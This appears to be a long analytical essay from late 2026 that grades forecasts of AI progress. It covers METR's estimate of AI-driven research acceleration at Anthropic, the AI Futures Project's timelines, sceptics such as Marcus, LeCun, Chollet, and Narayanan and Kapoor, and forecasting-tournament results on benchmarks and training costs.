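METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether the loop has started. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that faster growth in training computation did not explain the doubled pace of progress it had measured on well-specified tasks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. One likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits with speed-ups in three of the four measures it examined.

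The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for the 80%, so outsiders cannot check the most important step here. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

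Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explained what a doubling would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. If the growth in computation stays the same, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast.
2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is the square root of their product. A threefold pace with no extra computation then takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9.
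3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace rises over time. Cotra arrives at perhaps 10.

That is close to the 12 that staff reported, and Cotra called the match surprising. The match does not strongly confirm the estimate, because the poll is unreliable and the estimate rests on a chain of rough assumptions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the second step. METR ruled out training computation as the main cause, but not computation for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more computation too. Doubling their computation would halve the labour speed-up required under Cotra's formula, from 9 to 4.5.

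He also doubts that staff speed-ups are anywhere near so large. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computation, to use current models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This is probably the better way to ask, because people have to say what they would give up. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the 1.3 figure leaves out the help it gave, and the figure is for OpenAI, not Anthropic.

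### What the companies report about themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is based on ratings by Claude models, so it is not an independent measurement. It also measures the share of work Claude led, not how much faster the work went. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the work overall would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to help a great deal with the other 74%.

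In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...". Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed its newest model's unusually high score to extra computation and investment. AI also writes most of the code at Anthropic, where Claude's share is over 90%, but of the two companies only Anthropic appears to have sped up.

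In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases". His claim and the October report may describe different months, or AI may have replaced some human work without speeding up overall progress. The October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements and a company gains little by playing down its own progress.

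Tadepalli sees Google's return to the top tier as evidence against the loop. If AI uplift decided who led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Naam finds that the task lengths AI 2027 projected, at 80% success, are 111 times those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 114 times Google's. Missing context may explain part of that gap, but the scenario's AI was supposed to be doing this kind of work.

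### The November forecast and Erdil's case

METR's assessment surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues convert a doubling that is 80% due to AI into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which they say is five months ahead of AI 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median moved later again. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect the milestone in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

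Good forecasters change their minds after a surprise, but the surviving simulations come from a model that had just done badly, and the authors could not establish why. Many of the new dates also rest on the same redacted report, so their agreement adds little evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting.

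In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. Readers tended to merge these two conclusions. A twofold speed-up from extra labour, without extra computation, would rule out the most extreme claims that the need for experiments limits progress. It would not show that experiments won't become a limit as the speed-up grows.

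The researcher Ege Erdil thinks that limit matters more. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. In essays and on Patel's podcast in 2025, he had argued that AI research needs both labour and computation for experiments, so even a large number of automated researchers would soon be waiting for results. He had also argued that AI research is a small and unusual part of human work. Automating the rest will take abilities that need much more computation and data, and he expects these to come over many years as the economy invests in AI and deploys it.

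Tadepalli's first objection to the November forecast supports the second half of this case. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, and its findings do not show whether an AI that excels at that research could quickly learn medicine or management. The first half is now somewhat weaker, because Anthropic may already have doubled its pace, although nobody outside the company knows how much extra computation it used.

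The two forecasts overlap enough to score against each other. This comparison uses 50% for the AI Futures Project, the middle of its range, and 20% for Erdil. The 20% figure favors his critics because his window is a year longer.

| | Expert-beating AI by the end of 2027 | No such AI by then |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Erdil, at most 20% | 0.64 or more | 0.04 or less |

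### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding before the rest of AI research | AI writes most code at the leading companies, and people still direct most research | Held |
| AI makes work on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | METR's estimate implies 2 to 2.4 times at Anthropic, but Google reported no speed-up | Open |
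| August 2026 model: less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | METR's estimate implies 1.7 | Failed, if METR is right |
| Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | A year remains | Open |
| November 2026: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Its time has not come | Open |

The forecasts that are still open are conditional. In August the team clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

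The condition is reasonable, because a forecast of what is technically possible helps people decide whether to slow down. But it gives the forecasters an excuse that earlier ones lacked: if no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, they can blame every pause along the way. A fair assessment would use their own estimates of how long each pause delayed progress. For this pause, the AI Futures Project's "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'", published in December, estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which would account for almost none of a missed forecast.

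The milestones are harder to grade than the dates. The milestone of a superhuman AI researcher is reached when a company would rather dismiss its whole human research staff than work without AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. Graders would have to rely on questions like the one OpenAI asked its staff, and agree on the wording before seeing the answers.

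## Forecasts that current AI will stall or spread slowly

Forecasts of automated research assume that today's methods will keep improving and that the improvements will soon matter outside the laboratory. Sceptics dispute one or both assumptions, often on the basis of a single theory. Some predict a *ceiling*, an ability that systems of the current kind will never reach. Others predict a *gap*, in which AI scores well on tests long before it is equally useful at work. People often confuse the two, because someone who points to a chatbot's silly mistake may be predicting either one.

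### Marcus and the missing symbols

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Gary Marcus, the psychologist who defended Cyc with Lenat, argued that neural networks lack a reliable way of handling symbols. In his view, a network generalises from its training examples, so it is unreliable on cases that don't resemble them. An algebraic rule such as *x* = *y* + 2, by contrast, works for every number, including those nobody has tried. Marcus concluded that trustworthy AI would need both networks for recognising patterns and symbols for reasoning.

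He cited several failures as evidence. A Tesla did not recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road. Given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time, a program made entirely of symbolic rules beat the best neural networks 3 to 1. He also doubted the scaling laws, because they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He thought scaling was already starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

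Many of these failures did not last. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander put Marcus's old test questions to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and scored four and a half on another six that the original GPT-3 had failed. In its answer to the grape juice question, the thirsty person took a sip to check whether the juice had spoiled the taste. Alexander stressed that these results do not refute Marcus, since a model could answer every listed question and still lack something people have. But they do show that one model's mistakes were a poor guide to the next model's.

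Marcus has since described the essay more narrowly, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That claim is still open, and it has some support because companies did not rely only on ever larger training runs but also trained models to reason step by step and gave them tools. But the essay's title and its remarks about faltering progress led readers to expect AI's abilities to improve more slowly, which did not happen.

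### Seventeen confident forecasts and a bet

Marcus also publishes forecasts with dates, which few sceptics do. At the start of 2025, Marcus listed 25 predictions for the year in *Review of past predictions*, 17 of them with high confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct. About half of the 17 were forecasts that an existing situation would continue, for example that copyright lawsuits would go on and that the United States would have little AI regulation. Such forecasts are usually right over a single year. Others contradicted prominent people's expectations. Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, whereas Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of that year.

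Marcus's most precise forecast was that no single system would solve more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. The tasks come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, marked the forecast correct and thought AI could perhaps pass one task, answering questions about a new novel. A reader suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 could also pass a second, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines.

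The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027. Under the published terms, Marcus donates $2,000 if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by then, and otherwise Brundage donates $20,000. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to take Brundage's side. Both men promised to donate whatever the result, so the odds are only a loose guide to his confidence. In an early snapshot of the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting website Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance.

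The tasks are of very uneven difficulty:

- Six are things that ordinary adults or competent professionals do, such as following a film's plot, learning a new video game and writing a legal brief without inventing cases.
- One is turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.
- Three are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human involvement.

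If AI passes the first seven, Brundage still needs one of the last three. AI may not be close to passing the long-form writing task. In August 2026 Planned Obsolescence considered whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired one written by a human. The AI models that helped judge this all answered that it clearly could not. Brundage seems to have a better chance with the discovery task.

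Marcus's forecasts about company valuations fared worse. He predicted with medium confidence that valuations would start to fall in 2025, and later that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble. In November 2026 he admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that valuations had held up much longer than he expected. By then Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% from their level in May 2026, so a fall did come, but later than he had predicted.

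### Does the Riemann proof generalise?

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Yudkowsky pointed out that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

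Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof amazing but denies that it brings AGI much closer. He points out that Alpöge guided the models for months. The work also relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, written by hundreds or thousands of people. Biology, business and robotics have no such library and no mechanical way to check an answer. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which astonished people but changed little else.

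The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because that machine could only play chess, whereas Anthropic's models also write most of the company's software. The point about checking is much stronger, and Yudkowsky accepts something like it. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about how much that covers. Marcus is thinking of fields where answers are slow or expensive to verify, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where a programmer can try a new training method and measure the result. If Yudkowsky is right, the limit Marcus describes would apply to most jobs but not to AI research, which matters most for takeoff.

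The proof also partly supports Marcus's theory of hybrids. A symbolic program checked every step, as he would have wanted, and he had said in 2024 that checkable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. But in 2022 he expected symbols to supply the complex reasoning, and here neural networks generated the argument. The proof would probably not count in his bet, because experts guided the work for months and the rules suggest a limit of about ten person-weeks on each task.

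The mathematician Timothy Gowers also argued for a ceiling in mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, published in August 2026, Gowers (2026) called OpenAI's latest proofs extraordinarily impressive. But he reasoned that AI could not yet be better than everyone at every part of mathematics, because its speed would then have produced a flood of results. He expected his remarks to be out of date within months. In October, OpenAI released a broad range of new results at once. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that the company had not disclosed its method or failure rate, so nobody could tell whether the system was a step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean with no wider application. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about other fields, but it does not affect the proofs.

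### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI lacked a *world model*, an internal model that lets an animal predict what will happen next and what its own actions will change. In *Yann LeCun*, an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he contrasted a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a machine that still drives badly after millions of hours of simulated practice. The teenager already knows how objects move and can foresee what turning the wheel near a cliff would do, whereas a program that learns only by trial and error has to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

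LeCun's explanation is based on how much information each kind of training provides. In reinforcement learning, the program occasionally receives a single number as a score. Labeling a picture with one of 1,000 categories provides at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Predicting the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000 provides up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits per word, without human labels. Predicting video would provide far more, but nobody knew how to assign a probability to every possible next scene, as a program can for every word in a dictionary. LeCun therefore expected prediction to work well for language and thought that learning how the world works from video was still unsolved.

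According to Citi Newsroom, LeCun went further in June 2023, saying that language models have no understanding of physical reality because they learn only from text. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that machines cannot learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can. His examples can be compared with what later systems did.

| LeCun's claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Grade |
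|---|---|---|
| 2022: no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 | Failed |
| 2022 and 2024: machines cannot learn to drive in 20 hours | Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, after vastly more practice | Held so far |
| 2024: machines cannot learn household chores as a ten-year-old does | Robots succeed at set tasks in factories and simulations | Held so far |
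| 2023: language models are not as smart as a cat or a dog | There is no agreed test | Open |
| About 2025: language models will be largely obsolete within five years | They are still the leading systems | Open, with evidence against |

The last forecast comes from Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, which also reports that LeCun advised young developers not to work on these models.

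LeCun's failed example concerned knowledge that people can put into words, while the claims that have held concern action. Text turned out to contain a great deal of everyday physics, even if nobody wrote it down as physics. The line between the two is also becoming less clear. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in "Can language models drive a humanoid robot?", had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. The same month, Google DeepMind's "Gemini Robotics 2.5" reported that a real humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Both results are well short of what a child can do when given chores in an unfamiliar kitchen, but a model with no grasp of the physical world could not have produced them.

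LeCun can take some credit for arguing that text was not enough, since today's leading models also learn from images. But they are still language models of the general type he expected to fade.

LeCun and Marcus also disagree about how to fix AI's shortcomings. Marcus wants AI to have built-in symbolic machinery. LeCun told Fridman that people obviously learn their models of the world, or acquired them through evolution, and that he didn't know how to combine logical reasoning with efficient learning. Their shared doubts about language models therefore give little support to either man's theory of what is missing.

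### Chollet's tests of learning something new

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer known for the programming library Keras, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. By this definition, a model could pass any number of familiar exams without being intelligent.

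He built a test, ARC, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder version, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover.

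| Test | Early result for leading models | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o: about 5% in 2024 | o3: 76% in December 2024, or 88% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3: 3% in May 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Under 1% in March 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% in November 2026, or 100% on an adapted setup |

The early figures for the two newer tests come from "ARC-AGI-2" (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) and "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026). Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's latest figures in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, higher than Astra.

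Before December 2024 Chollet regarded language models as a detour on the way to AGI. OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, partly changed his mind. He wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had not met before, which earlier language models could not do, and that people would have to revise their intuitions about what AI can do. He still denied that it was AGI, because it failed some very easy puzzles. He also predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might cut o3's score to below 30%, while a smart person would still get over 95% without training. o3 scored 3%, so his forecast for the model held. In 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. He remained doubtful about the industry's finances, and jessicata records that he replied "What cannot go on forever eventually stops" when the subject was an AI bubble that might burst in 2026.

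AI scored poorly on the first ARC test for five years, on the second for about a year and a half and on the third for about eight months. Anyone who took these low scores as a sign of a permanent limit was wrong. But Chollet had also claimed that success on familiar tests hides weakness on unfamiliar ones, and he was right, since models that excelled at the existing tests scored close to zero on each new one. The shrinking intervals suggest that this weakness is getting easier to fix.

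The high scores also need careful reading because his definition concerns efficiency, and o3 used about 170 times as much computation for its best result as for its lower-scoring one. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra gained 30 points when people changed how the model connected to the test, so part of a model's apparent ability to learn may depend on the engineering around it.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a symbolic program, with no neural network, that solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural network, it reached 32% on a contest's leaderboard, better than either did alone. This fits Marcus's case for hybrids at a small scale. However, the 95.8% at the top of the table went to a large trained model, and Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

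### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades, even if AI keeps improving. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world through slow adoption. They separate three stages that move at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use the products. A hospital or a bank has to know how often a tool fails before relying on it, and may have to reorganise its staff to benefit. Erdil's case for long timelines also depends on how slowly AI spreads through the economy.

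A better score on a test cannot refute this theory, so the evidence has to come from use. The number of people who use AI grew very quickly. OpenAI had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, by its own count in "DevDay 2026 Recap". Use inside organisations looks shallower:

- A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 ("Goldman crunches the layoff math"). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%.
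- Among US employees, 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily, as Gallup found in "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work" (November 2026).
- The share of companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit stayed flat at 37% in McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026).

The flat 37% fits the theory best, because it suggests that many firms have the tools but have not yet gained from them. Revenue fits less well, since Anthropic's was growing several-fold a year in 2026, much faster than electricity companies ever grew. But its revenue of $47 billion a year in May was less than a tenth of one per cent of world output, and customers can pay for a tool for some time before they learn to profit from it.

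Events in 2025 also fit the theory. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had promised that AI agents would bring a "digital labor revolution". Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents outside programming fell far short. One spent fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Dario Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, a prediction jessicata marked false. AI's share of Anthropic's own code passed 90% in September 2026, about a year after the deadline, even though the company is among those best placed to use its models.

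### Paid projects and everyday work

The *Remote Labor Index* measures usefulness more directly. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often a judge rates the result at least as good as the human professional's. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the new model's leading rivals of two months earlier.

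That is a serious problem for anyone who expects the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work to last for decades. It is a smaller problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a client cannot know in advance whether a project will be among the two in five that succeed. Somebody has to check the work, and for some projects checking may take nearly as long as doing it.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none passed. Graders marked the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of test scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble recognising the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so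 asking a model to review itself would not have fixed the problem.

An earlier Epoch AI article, *How close is AI to taking my job*, had forecast much the same. A researcher tried AI on tasks from their own work and found that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine but needed rewriting from scratch. The researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would write one worth publishing on the first try by the end of 2026. They put the chance of AI rebuilding an interactive economic model at 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. The November test used different tasks, so it can't settle these forecasts, but nothing in it suggests they were too cautious.

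### Why forecasts of a gap did better

| Forecast | Type | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: scaling is faltering on reasoning and common sense | Ceiling | Models kept improving on both, partly through new training methods | Failed |
| Marcus, 2022: trustworthy AI needs networks and symbols together | Ceiling | Symbolic checkers are important in mathematics, but networks do most of the reasoning | Partly held |
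| Marcus, 2025: at most four of the ten tasks by the end of the year | Ceiling for one year | AI could perhaps do one or two | Held |
| Marcus, 2025: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Ceiling for two years | A year remains, and people dispute the definition | Open |
| Chollet, 2024: a new test may cut o3's score to under 30% | Gap | It scored 3% | Held |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025: transformative effects take decades | Gap | Shallow use in most firms so far, with fast gains on paid projects | Open |

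Forecasters who predict a ceiling have to know what a method can never do, but their evidence has usually been a list of things it could not do yet. Dreyfus made the same leap when he went from the faults of hand-written rules to the limits of digital computers. A gap between test scores and practical use is easier to predict because its causes, such as unreliability and the work of checking outputs, are already visible and change more slowly than the scores. Marcus's one-year forecasts of what AI would not do were right for a similar reason, since most things change little in a year.

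The contrast is less clear than the table suggests. Bold forecasts about 2025 were also mostly wrong. They tended to overestimate AI, according to jessicata, who notes that people who publish notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. Sceptics looked better because they were compared with that group. In 2023, jessicata underestimated AI, forecasting that it would probably still fail a simple word puzzle or one much like it, which reasoning models later solved.

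Forecasts of a gap between what AI can do and how much companies benefit from it should also say how fast they expect that gap to change. The share of freelance projects on which AI agents match professionals rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, and "decades" is a long time at that pace. If agents come to match professionals on nearly all the projects while the share of companies that see any effect on profit stays near 37%, Narayanan and Kapoor will have strong evidence that adoption is the limit. If the two shares rise together, the gap was mostly due to AI's limited ability, and better models are closing it.

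## How forecasters who combined many sources did on the same questions

Kurzweil's optimism and Marcus's scepticism each rested mainly on one explanation of what drives or limits AI. To tell whether that hurt their forecasts, we need to compare them with forecasts on the same questions by people who didn't rely on a single explanation. Since 2016 several groups have forecast AI progress by combining trends, expert opinion, one another's arguments and *base rates* (how often something has happened in similar past cases). Enough of their questions have now resolved to make the comparison.

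### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report that uses the results, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), describes how the participants worked:

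1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters joined online groups of superforecasters, and experts joined groups of experts, to discuss the questions.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The members debated again, and each submitted new forecasts.

Most participants spent dozens of hours on their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecaster, so for distant dates the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict the other participants' forecasts and earn more the closer they get.

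According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce shared estimates. But neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote. Hadshar reports that the experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

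The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Across all topics, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

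Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. In Tetlock's 2005 study, mechanical extrapolation also beat the foxes. The institute adds that the mix of questions favoured simple rules, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

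Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tests are MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
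|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The fast improvement of language models pushed all four results in the same direction, so together they favour the experts by little more than the factor of two to four from a single question. If the questions had been independent, the four ratios would multiply to a factor of about 65, or six bits on the scale that Christiano used for his bet with Yudkowsky.

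### What the largest training run would cost

Cotra and the tournament's participants also forecast how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and their high-end estimate was $70 million. Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025, with a conservative estimate of $300 million.

For 2024, the best candidate is GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 leading chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The midpoints on a log scale give

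63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Even the low end of every range gives $130 million, nearly four times the superforecasters' median. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. Cotra's forecast was about twice that estimate, while the superforecasters' was about an eleventh of it. Cotra had made her forecast roughly two years earlier, with less information.

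Cotra started from what a company could afford if it thought the result would be valuable, based on the cash and borrowing power of firms such as Google. According to Hadshar, many tournament participants instead multiplied the current training cost by a modest factor. Some argued that training costs had been stable at about $10 million for several years and that major companies were cutting back.

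Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most computation-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A forecaster who started from $10 million in 2022 and applied that rate would have reached about $75 million by the end of 2024, so the starting figure was also too low. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the superforecasters, whose answers implied that spending would grow 6 to 11% a year, with another model of AI timelines, which assumed 34 to 91%. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the largest run grew about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly 100% a year.

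Superforecasters did better than Cotra on one of Cotra's other inputs. Their answers about the efficiency of image classifiers imply that the required computation halves every 1.6 years. Cotra assumed 2 to 3.5 years for a transformative model, and Epoch later estimated about nine months. The superforecasters were answering a narrower question, though. Like Cotra, they expected progress to be slower than the measured pace of a halving every 13 to 16 months, but they expected less of a slowdown.

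### A crowd that expected AGI soon

The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked readers around the end of 2024 to forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents worked in or had studied AI, but usually for five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast combines many judgments, so it counts as eclectic, but most respondents already shared the outlook behind AI 2027.

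| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
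| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

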